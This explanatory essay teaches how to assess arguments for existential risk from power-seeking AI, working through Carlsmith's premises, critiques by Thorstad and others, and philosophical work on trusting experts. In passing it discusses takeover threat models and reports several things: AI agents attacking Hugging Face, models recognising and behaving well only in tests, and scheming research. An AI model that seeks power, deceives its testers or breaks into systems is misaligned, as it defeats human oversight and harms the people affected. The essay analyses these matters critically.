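1. Write the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who accepts all of them must accept the conclusion.
2. Mark each premise as a conceptual claim, a fact about present systems, an engineering forecast or a claim about society. If a premise mixes several of these, split it.
3. Name the people who hold the evidence for each premise.
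4. Write down an observation that would count against it.
5. Check a sample of the technical claims with practitioners or in their literature.
6. Weaken the premises one at a time and see how far the conclusion moves.

Several errors in the sample from step 5 are a reason to distrust the claims that weren't checked. The sample should include claims the conclusion depends on, because an author can get those wrong even when every incidental fact is right.

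### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a good one to practise on because Carlsmith numbers his premises and gives each a probability. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand reasonably well what they could do if they gained power over people.

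The table shows his probabilities beside those of a group of superforecasters. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, collected their figures in 2023 with funding from Open Philanthropy, which employed him at the time. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Kind of claim | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
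| 1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% | Engineering forecast | AI researchers, chip makers |
| 2. There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | Society, partly engineering | AI companies, their customers, economists |
| 3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | Engineering forecast | Alignment researchers |
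| 4. Some systems will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | Engineering and society | Security specialists, regulators |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | Mainly society | Political scientists, military and emergency planners |
| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | Conceptual and moral | Philosophers, and anyone with a view on what matters |
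| All six | about 5% | 1% | | |

The six premises are forecasts, and facts about present systems are evidence for them. To find those facts, a reader has to match the premises to more specific claims, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) does. One such claim is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are still in training or already in use. Researchers can test current models for that knowledge, and Coxon's remark that models now recognise tests is a report about the same kind of knowledge.

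Writing out the premises also exposes definitions that affect the probabilities. Carlsmith uses "incentives" loosely in premise 2, which makes the premise easier to accept because it doesn't require people to want power-seeking machines. If people will buy tables and the most efficient tables to make are flammable, he counts that as an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer a fireproof one.

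### What a philosopher can support alone

Premise 6, that a future in which people have permanently lost control would be a disaster, is the closest to a philosopher's own subject. Carlsmith doubts the objection that very intelligent machines would discover what is right and build a good world. He points out that a machine programmed to lose at chess would not start trying to win as it became more intelligent. But he also says he had not thought much about this premise. He gave it 95% and the superforecasters gave it 40%, so disagreement about the premise that requires the least engineering knowledge still changes the total probability by a factor of more than two.

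A philosopher can also say what would follow if engineers built systems of a certain kind. Some writers hope to get further than this and use instrumental convergence to support premises 3 and 4, on the grounds that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this runs together three different claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
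- Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Many would be likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The argument for catastrophe needs to show that an AI system would disempower humanity, but the usual reasoning supports only the claim that power would help the system achieve its goals. Thorstad, a philosopher himself, notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument therefore also has to show that an AI system would care too little about the consequences to hold back.

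Thorstad also raises a problem for Alexander Turner's theorems that most random goals favour staying switched on. In Turner's model, an agent that is switched off stays in a single state for ever, while one that stays on can reach many states. Thorstad replaces the single state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same mathematics implies that most goals favour going there, so engineers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. It seems more likely that an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting as much the same. In that case, the number of states an option leads to is weak evidence of whether the agent will choose it.

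Finding this problem took only a close reading of the theorem. The problem removes one reason to think AI systems will resist being switched off, but it is not evidence that they won't. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs further assumptions about how engineers build the systems, how well the systems learn and what they learn from. Philosophers cannot supply these assumptions on their own.

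Thorstad's own case also depends on such assumptions. AI systems have often learned the wrong goal in simple settings. One, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad thinks systems trained on most of human knowledge are much less likely to make such mistakes. As evidence, he asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

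The model's answer shows that it can recognise a terrible plan, but not what it would do while pursuing a difficult task. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, for instance, recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack was very far from disempowering humanity, so it does not refute him, but it does show that his test measured the wrong thing and that sceptical arguments need the same technical checks as alarming ones.

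### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 would have looked weaker if AI had stopped improving after 2021, but the Hugging Face agents carried out plans with many steps, so planning at least is no longer speculative. Carlsmith gave premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mainly because collections of narrow, specialised programs might do most useful work as well as agents. If customers had preferred those programs, he should have lowered his probability that the premise is true, but companies now sell AI agents as products.

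Premise 3 is harder to test. A training method that reliably prevented power-seeking would count against it, and Carlsmith thinks it plausible that training strongly against any power-seeking researchers can observe would help a lot. But a system might behave well in tests only because it recognised them. He treats this as a fairly specific possibility, since the system would have to care about being deployed and escape detection. If a less careful writer took good behaviour in a test as a sign of hidden bad intentions, no test result could count against the premise. A fair defender of premise 3 would describe in advance a result that would change her mind, such as good behaviour in situations the system could not distinguish from real use.

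Accidents could provide evidence about premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before any that costs $1 trillion, which he compares to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Premise 4 would become less likely if companies and governments fixed the causes of these early failures, and more likely if they carried on as before. People who study regulators and companies are best placed to judge this.

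The spot check in step 5 requires some judgment about which claims to check. For example, Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison between neurons, which fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and computer chips, whose clocks tick about ten million times faster. A reader could confirm these figures in a few minutes, but that would do little to test the argument, because none of its six premises depends on the ratio and one clock tick is not equivalent to one neuron firing.

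A better claim to test is his expectation that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release, unless systems deceived the testers. If testing misses many problems, premises 3 and 4 become more likely. A reader could compare what AI companies reported before releasing a model with what users later found, and ask an evaluator which failures the tests had missed. The Hugging Face attack is mixed evidence, because the test exposed dangerous behaviour only after the agents had broken into another company.

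### How the conclusion moves

Carlsmith's total is the product of his six figures:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

Halving any one premise's probability halves the total, so the important premises are those whose probabilities new evidence could change by a large factor. Raising premise 1 to 100% would bring the total to only about 8%, but if premise 5 fell from 40% to the superforecasters' 5%, the total would be about 0.6%. On these numbers, someone who wants to lower the estimate substantially should study how societies contain disasters before arguing about when powerful AI will arrive.

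The comparison with the superforecasters supports the same conclusion. Multiplying the first three premises gives 21% on Carlsmith's figures and 42% on theirs, so they thought it twice as likely as he did that people would build such systems and find them hard to make safe. Multiplying the last three gives 25% on his figures and 0.5% on theirs. Their optimism therefore came almost entirely from their views on how much damage the systems would do, whether it would spread to all of humanity and whether the result would be a catastrophe. Neither AI researchers nor philosophers are the main experts on most of these questions.

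In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises, so a reader can't tell from the note what had changed his mind. Keeping his last three figures and adopting the superforecasters' first three would give about 10%, but so would many other changes. The double-digit estimate he gave in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* has no 2070 deadline, so it is not simply an update of the earlier number.

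Carlsmith never claimed much precision. His central estimate varied with his mood from about 1% to 10%, and when he tried low and high figures for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who filled in his own numbers without looking at Carlsmith's, got 3% and then thought 4% more accurate, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Shah answered the same six questions, and any fault in how those questions divide the problem would affect both results.

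Multiplying a group's estimates for each premise can give a misleading total. The superforecasters' estimates multiply to about 0.2%, but their combined estimate for all six premises together was 1%. This difference need not be a mistake. Suppose one person gives two premises 90% each and another gives them 10% each. Their products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers to each premise first gives 50% for both, and a product of 25%. People who are worried about one step of an argument tend to be worried about the next, and combining the estimates for each step separately hides this.

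### When multiplying misleads

Some critics think that breaking an argument into stages makes its conclusion look less likely than it is. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than twenty years, calls this the multiple stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises produces a lower overall probability. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, while twelve give 28%, even if the longer list only describes the same events in more detail. People also have to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones had come true, which is hard to imagine. Someone estimating premise 5 has to picture a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, and may think of the present world instead.

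Carlsmith accepts both points. He adds that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false, for example if engineers built a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He tried the argument again with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He admits this is weak support, because he was already used to thinking about the original six. But in a reply to a reader of his draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI, he pointed out that refusing to divide a claim can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true, so someone who answers "50%" may not have noticed that the answer depends on how governments respond.

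Dividing the question differently can also raise the estimate of risk. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that humanity may need many things to go right to survive. If survival took five successes, each 80% likely given the others, the chance of surviving would be only 33%. Someone reluctant to call any success more than 80% likely would then reach a high estimate of risk, although the same reluctance led to a low one before.

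Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival but treat it differently. They describe four ways in which humanity could come through:

- AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity, because the science is too hard.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that stop them from destroying humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any systems that would.

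Disaster requires all four of these to fail. Cappelen and colleagues think this shifts the burden of proof, because a sceptic who calls the disaster speculative must also say which of the four will prevent it. This demand is useful because the sceptic's answer may be speculative too. A ban would have to last for thousands of years and hold against countries that could gain from breaking it, so someone who relies on one is speculating as much as any pessimist.

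They also conclude that an optimist would need to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk, but how confident depends on what counts as significant. If each of the four had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, the risk would be about 6%. At 70% each, it would be 0.8%. A sceptic might think 70% modest, but someone who finds a 0.8% chance of losing everything intolerable would want better odds. These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years and do not count a mere loss of political control as failing to survive.

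In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. The first uses past cases, as when an insurer counts car accidents. The second uses a well-tested theory, as when an astronomer calculates an asteroid's path. The third is subjective judgment. Extinction through AI has no past cases and no such theory, so they regard the published estimates as guesses that look more rigorous than they are because they are expressed as numbers. They also point out that a good record on ordinary forecasts does not establish skill at estimating very rare events.

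This objection is strong against a government that would treat 5% and 10% as measurements and adopt different policies for each. It is weaker against using the numbers to find out where people disagree. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the engineering and much less worried about what would follow, which we would not have learned from statements like "I think AI risk is serious" and "I think it is exaggerated".

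### Diamond machines and mirror bacteria

A spot check can have very different results depending on the argument. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky gave an example of how a superintelligent AI might kill everyone. It would order proteins over the internet and persuade someone to mix them, and the proteins would build microscopic machines he called "diamondoid bacteria". These would copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, enter people's blood and kill them all at once.

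In 2023, the physicist who blogs as titotal examined the claim that "diamondoid bacteria" could pose a threat by reading the research on building diamond-like structures atom by atom. He found a small literature, mostly computer simulations. A group at the University of Nottingham had tried to test the ideas in the laboratory but had not come close to building a working machine, let alone one that could copy itself. He found no research programme on diamondoid bacteria and concluded that they were not a realistic threat in the near future.

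A competent outsider can do this kind of check, and here it shows that the example did not rest on an established technology. It does not show that a superintelligence would be harmless, since Yudkowsky meant the machines only as an illustration and an AI might use another method. He could also reply that a superintelligence would solve problems that have defeated human researchers. But the argument would then rest on a general premise about superintelligence having abilities that nobody can describe, and the vivid details about diamond should not make a reader more confident in that premise.

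In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria and published a technical report of about 300 pages. They included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been working towards a mirror cell and stopped. Many of life's molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and use right-handed sugars in their DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse this. Nobody has made one, but some biologists had hoped to, partly to learn how life works.

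Their argument depends on molecular shape. Immune systems recognise many invaders by fitting molecules together, and a mirror-image molecule might not fit. For the same reason, viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably could not infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria might therefore cause infections that bodies could not fight, and spread through the environment with few natural enemies. The scientists estimated that making such an organism was at least a decade away. They also considered arguments against their conclusion, such as that the organism might not find enough food in a world full of molecules of the wrong handedness, but they thought it might live on nutrients that have no handedness.

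The mirror-organism and diamond-machine arguments both concern a self-copying thing that does not exist. But most premises of the mirror argument are claims about immune systems, viruses and nutrients that biologists can test now with mirror-image molecules, without making a mirror organism. The people best able to find a mistake in that argument were among its authors, and some of them had a professional reason to hope they were wrong. The diamond-machine argument had no comparable body of evidence.

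Later reactions have made the mirror warning somewhat more credible without settling it. Scientists discussed it at several international meetings in 2025, and many agreed that nobody should make mirror bacteria, but they disagreed about how much earlier-stage research to restrict. The Chinese biologist Ting Zhu, who builds mirror-image molecules, argued against stopping work on mirror-image proteins, which are promising as drugs because they break down slowly in the body. Zhu is a builder with an interest in continuing, and Adamala was a builder who gave something up, but neither fact is evidence of who is right about the immune system.

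### When an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, a 2007 essay on the ethics of nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann described arguments that begin with a possible technology, stop treating it as only a possibility partway through, and end with a problem that seems to need attention today. He called this fault a "radical foreshortening of the conditional", and even a careful technical check can miss it.

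Carlsmith states the conditions attached to his probabilities, but readers can still make the mistake of dropping them. He gave premise 5 a probability of 40%, conditional on the four earlier premises. A journalist who left out that condition could report that he saw a 40% chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity. He assigned that outcome a probability of about 5%, which is the product of the first five figures.

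Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for similar problems in 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, selected after searching two large databases in September 2024. They found many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when a catastrophe would become unavoidable. Some authors assumed that machines would become conscious or develop their own motives, and few considered the companies, infrastructure and politics on which AI depends. The sample leaves out books and reports, so it does not cover *Superintelligence* or Carlsmith's argument. The review also can't show that the papers' conclusions are false.

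Bareis and colleagues think that nobody can prove or disprove such futures, and that readers can judge only how plausible they are. This seems right about a scenario as a whole but too pessimistic about its parts. Researchers can run experiments to find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even though they cannot do the same for human extinction.

David Thorstad has raised a related worry on his blog that estimates of existential risk tend to be highest where they are hardest to check. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the risk over the next century at about 1 in a million for asteroids and 1 in 10 for AI. Astronomers can check the first estimate by tracking asteroids, but nobody can track a superintelligence. This pattern could arise because people overestimate dangers they cannot examine, or because they have already dealt with many of the dangers they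 understand. It is therefore a reason to examine the higher estimates more closely, but not by itself a reason to lower them.

Many philosophers hoped to show that AI would be dangerous while assuming almost nothing about it. In his paper, Thorstad argues that little follows from such minimal assumptions. This suggests that a philosopher should say what kind of AI system she has in mind and how it was trained before she says how likely it is to seek power.

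Experiments can also make a speculative argument look better supported than it is. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compared research on whether AI systems scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who were fond of the apes reported remarkable conversations, but later study of video recordings suggested that a chimpanzee called Nim was often imitating his teachers. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar faults in work on scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, a lack of proper comparisons and a readiness to describe models in human terms.

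This criticism is relevant to premises 3 and 4, because people often cite these experiments in support of both. A good experiment would define scheming in advance, then compare how often it happens when the model has something to gain and when it doesn't. The criticism of staged anecdotes does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, which came later and was not staged. But the criticism of describing models in human terms still does, because investigators could not establish why the agents acted as they did.

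### How much evidence do high stakes require?

Supporters of the argument can accept many of these criticisms and still say that waiting for better evidence is reckless. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price proposes as a safety rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. He cites the philosopher Heather Douglas on how institutions act without certainty and set their standard of proof according to which mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because missing a real heart attack is so dangerous. A criminal court instead lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is so bad.

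Price's historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986, killing seven people. The engineers who supplied seals for its rockets had warned that the seals could fail in cold weather. The night before the launch, they spent hours arguing for a delay. NASA officials reacted with disdain, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the rate at about 1 in 100.

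For AI, Price suggests a safety standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 1% is 100,000 times higher. He therefore thinks that people who want to set the risk aside need much stronger proof than people who want it taken seriously.

The *Challenger* case supports listening to warnings, but it is less helpful about speculative ones. The engineers knew the seals, had data on how they behaved in the cold and could name the part that would fail. Price acknowledges that their expertise was unusually clear. Yudkowsky's warning about diamond machines had no comparable knowledge or data behind it. The higher stakes, eight billion deaths instead of seven, are a reason to investigate his claim sooner, but they do not make it more likely to be true.

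Without this distinction, the rule would let anyone demand any sacrifice by inventing a terrible danger that is too obscure to check. Policies meant to prevent one catastrophe can also cause others. A ban on AI research, for example, could make a disaster more likely if it left the research to a secret military project. Price's asymmetry is most convincing when the precaution carries no comparable danger.

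The right standard of evidence therefore also depends on the proposed action. Agreeing not to make mirror bacteria means giving up relatively little, because nobody has made any and most of the useful research can continue without them. Ending AI development would mean giving up a technology that many people already use and that might help to cure diseases. Cappelen and colleagues consider bans extending to all machine learning, or even all programming languages. A government could reasonably require companies to test their models for power-seeking based on a 1% risk estimate it only partly trusts, but want far better evidence before banning programming.

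## How should a listener who knows neither field decide whom to believe?

Few people will write out an argument's premises and check each one with specialists. Most hear an engineer and a philosopher disagree in a news segment and have to decide how seriously to take each. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that some smart people take the danger of extinction seriously and others call it hysterical nonsense.

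Plato raised a similar problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether one person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no time or ability to become an expert. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in experts has to be blind. Goldman thought novices could sometimes do better, and examined five kinds of evidence they might use:

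- the arguments the two experts give, and how each answers the other
- whether other experts agree with them
- what people who can judge expertise think of them, including the institutions that award degrees
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Suppose someone who trains language models says on television that AI will almost certainly not wipe out humanity, and a philosopher replies that there is a one in five chance it will.

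### Waiting for the eclipse

Goldman calls a statement esoteric for people who cannot tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can. Most of what the builder says about training methods is esoteric for the viewers. But an esoteric statement can become exoteric. Goldman's example is the prediction of a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2000 most people could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to see. Someone who has watched several such forecasts come true can conclude that astronomers have a reliable method, even without understanding it.

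Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. It is most convincing when a question has many possible answers. For example, a doctor who repeatedly picks a medicine that works from tens of thousands is probably not guessing.

Nobody could confirm a forecast of extinction afterwards. Survival would not refute the philosopher either, since she gave humanity a four in five chance of surviving. Listeners can only check intermediate predictions, such as whether AI systems will pass a certain test by a certain date or break into another company's computers. The builder may well have the better record on these, and listeners can ask both speakers for predictions they wrote down in advance. But a good record would not settle the argument, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-range accuracy and views on extinction.

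### Who answers whom

Listeners might also judge the arguments, which Goldman says they can do in two ways. They can assess whether the premises are true and support the conclusion, which is difficult when only specialists can check the premises. Or they can watch how the speakers answer each other. If the philosopher says that an AI system might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested, and the builder never responds, listeners can notice this without knowing whether she is right. If the builder repeatedly leaves her points unanswered, that is some evidence that she knows the subject better.

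Goldman warns that quick, smooth answers may only reflect practice at debating. Levy is more pessimistic and expects a well-prepared debater to seem more convincing than an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. Philosophers argue for a living, so listeners should be careful about crediting a philosopher with knowledge of AI just because she argues well.

Listeners may also struggle to tell which argument a speaker should be answering. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that critics say their work will destroy the world, but that there is no standard argument or text to answer. A builder can therefore seem evasive when he is answering a different version of the argument. Listeners should compare his reply with what the philosopher said, and the philosopher should say which version she defends.

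### Credentials and counting heads

A builder's job at a leading AI company and a philosopher's professorship each show that people who understand the field thought the person was good at it. Neither credential certifies skill in estimating the chance of human extinction, and no institution offers one that does. Listeners cannot easily rely on their own impressions instead, since markers who did not know the field gave specialists and outsiders nearly the same scores in Harry Collins's physics test.

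The listener could instead count how many experts agree with each speaker. Goldman thinks this can mislead, and imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. A thousand followers provide no more evidence than the guru alone, even though each of them is as reliable as he is.

He shows why with probabilities. Let H be the claim that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. When listeners learn that an expert, X, believes H, they should multiply their odds on H by this ratio:

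P(X believes H | H is true) / P(X believes H | H is false)

When they learn that Y agrees, they should multiply again, by:

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Suppose there is an 80% chance that X would believe a claim, H, if it were true, and a 40% chance if it were false. X's belief is then twice as likely if H is true, so listeners who started at even odds should move to 2 to 1, or 67%, when they learn that X believes it. If Y goes along with X 90% of the time whether or not H is true, Y's agreement adds no evidence and they should stay at 67%. But if Y checks X's reasoning, and would agree 90% of the time if H were true and 45% if it were false, Y's agreement doubles the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%.

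Y can learn of the danger from X and still provide new evidence, as long as she looks for objections and would change her mind if she found a good one.

David Coady, another philosopher, replied in *When Experts Disagree* (2006) that agreement can count as evidence even when people's opinions are not independent, because followers may have good reasons for choosing whom to follow. If listeners don't know how reliable X is, many sensible people's reliance on X is some evidence that X deserves it. The calculation above leaves this out because it fixes X's reliability in advance. Coady still thought that counting opinions could mislead listeners, and he used the economists' idea of an information cascade to explain how. In a cascade, people set aside their own evidence because those before them seem to know better, so the agreement of many people may rest on what the first few thought.

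People who agree about AI are neither fully independent of one another nor like the followers of Goldman's guru. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% was "not unreasonable". Hinton had been warning about AI since he left Google in 2023, so he was not copying Hubinger, but his reaction to someone else's number is weaker support than arriving at it himself. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists others who left AI companies and raised concerns before Jacob Coxon did, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. They left at different times and had separate experiences to report, but they came from a handful of companies and probably knew one another's arguments.

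Coady's reply helps most when followers can judge the person they follow. A young researcher who defers to Hinton about neural networks can look at his record in that field, but it is harder to see how she could judge his reliability on whether governments will control AI in time. The same applies to sceptics who defer to a few famous sceptics.

### Money and reputation

A listener can often discover a speaker's interests more easily than their expertise. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of the difference could arise because companies pay for studies of their most promising drugs. Still, knowing only who had paid for a report would have given a reader a useful clue to its conclusion.

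A builder paid partly in company shares could lose money when a government restricts AI, which gives him a reason to play down the danger. Critics also suspect builders who emphasize the danger. The AI researcher Andrew Ng says in *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025) that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, and that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors with regulation. Ng runs AI businesses himself, so he also has a stake in what governments decide.

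The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander rejects all such explanations in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that AI researchers outside the big companies are just as worried. He cites AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 researchers, most of whom, he says, were academics with no company affiliation. In that survey, 72% of respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

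The survey is good evidence that worry about AI is more than company advertising. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because staff at the leading companies were probably underrepresented. The leaders' early warnings count against the idea that they invented the danger to sell products. But a sincere belief can also be profitable, and a company might repeat a warning more often because it attracts attention.

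Accusations about motives can explain almost anything a builder says. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* mentions another theory that companies want to slow AI down because they have spent too much on a race nobody can win. On these accounts, builders raise the alarm to attract investment or because they have invested too much, and they stay calm to protect their shares. A listener who accepts all of these accounts will distrust builders whatever they say, without learning anything about AI.

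The philosopher has interests too. If donors who want to prevent human extinction pay her salary, her income may depend on the danger being serious. She may also have built her reputation on warnings that she would be embarrassed to withdraw, and a sceptic who has spent years mocking such warnings would find it just as hard to back down. Goldman worries most about biases shared by a whole field, because an outsider cannot detect them by checking whether colleagues agree. He mentions researchers who habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders to win funding, which could happen both in AI research and in research on its risks.

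Statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as Coxon's when he resigned before his shares vested, are some evidence of sincerity. A researcher paid by donors who worry about extinction would provide similar evidence by publishing a lower estimate of the risk than before.

### Anderson's tests and Levy's objection

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposed more detailed tests for citizens who have to vote on policies based on science they cannot assess. Her main example was climate change. She ranked speakers by expertise, from people with no scientific training, through scientists from other fields, to active researchers in the specialty and its leaders. She then asked whether they were honest, and counted conflicts of interest, misleading claims and distorted accounts of their opponents as reasons for doubt. Finally, she asked whether they handled evidence responsibly.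 Someone who avoids peer review, or keeps repeating a claim without answering those who refuted it, fails this test. She also said citizens should find out whether the specialists agree. She thought anyone with an ordinary education and internet access could make these judgments.

Her tests work well for climate change because most specialists agree. They are less decisive for the two people on television. The builder ranks above the philosopher on how neural networks behave, but neither ranks highly on epidemics or on relations between governments. AI researchers also disagree widely about extinction, so there is no consensus to follow. The tests for honesty and responsibility still apply to both speakers.

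Levy accepts that people use tests like Goldman's and Anderson's, and that the tests screen out some unreliable speakers. But he argues that novices cannot use them to settle hard cases, because using them well takes expertise that novices lack.

His clearest example concerns independence. People who reject climate science often admit that most scientists disagree with them but blame groupthink. To judge that charge, a novice would have to know how much scientists should rely on one another. They already do so a great deal. Coauthors usually cannot repeat each other's work, and biologists who have never studied the theory of evolution closely still accept it partly on trust. The right amount of trust varies between specialties, so a novice would have to know a specialty to say whether its members trust one another too much. Counting citations does not solve the problem, because a critic whom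 nobody cites may have weak evidence or may have a good argument that the field is ignoring.

Levy thinks a novice who confidently judges which experts to believe is doing something like epistemic trespassing. In his view, tests for choosing between experts only help people extend trust they already have to new speakers and claims. The tests will usually lead people who trust good sources to other good ones, but can make people who trust bad sources surer of their mistakes. He recommends giving up the search for a general solution and promoting better trust.

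For AI, this might mean building institutions that deserve trust, such as evaluators who can examine unreleased models and are free to publish what they find. That would help future listeners more than current ones. If Levy is right, current listeners should be modest about any verdict they reach, but they don't need expertise in AI to notice that a speaker misquoted an opponent.

### Alexander and Pinker

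In September 2026, a long public argument about AI catastrophe began between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, neither of whom builds AI systems. Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, had expressed scepticism about AI catastrophes in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast with two endings. In one, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

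On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that such debates reward clever put-downs and that their results depend on who is in the audience. He thought bets should be about predictions that people can verify, not about which speaker persuades a crowd. In his own open letter, Alexander agreed that debates are bad for finding the truth and admitted that he had wanted to watch Pinker squirm.

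Alexander then answered Pinker's arguments. One was that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes "perfect omniscience". Pinker thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. A lay reader can check some of the claims in this part of the exchange:

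| Claim | What a lay reader can do |
|---|---|
| Current models can work out that two trophies and one more make three | Ask a chatbot |
| Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that models would become much more capable | Read his original statements in full |
| One general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' test scores | Confirm that the study reports this, but not judge its statistics |
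| An unreleased OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow | Wait for mathematicians to agree |
| Fear of superintelligence depends on imagining an omniscient machine | See whether the people who are worried say so |
| AI will eventually surpass people at everything | Nothing yet |

Readers can also judge Alexander's main analogy for themselves. He cites a joke paper from 2017 which argues that machines can never be larger than people, because size has many dimensions and no object is bigger in every sense. A cruise ship is obviously bigger than a person, and Alexander thinks some minds could be smarter in the same obvious way. This is a good answer to anyone who says that comparing intelligence makes no sense, but it does not address Pinker's point about experiments. A machine much smarter than any biologist might still have to wait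 for cells to grow when testing whether a new virus works.

### What the old predictions show

In 2022 Pinker, Alexander and Gary Marcus debated whether language models would keep improving. Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed at simple sums. Alexander expected larger models to get them right, and says Pinker guessed they would not. In 2023 Pinker noted that a model could not work out that someone who was alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that models would "improve exponentially".

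Alexander was right about the sums. Pinker has admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese news report. This is awkward for him because he had accused people who worry about AI of losing touch with several fields, including "real AI", in a 2023 statement that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *Steven Pinker on existential risk*. His record is a good reason to give less weight to his doubts about what future models will be able to do.

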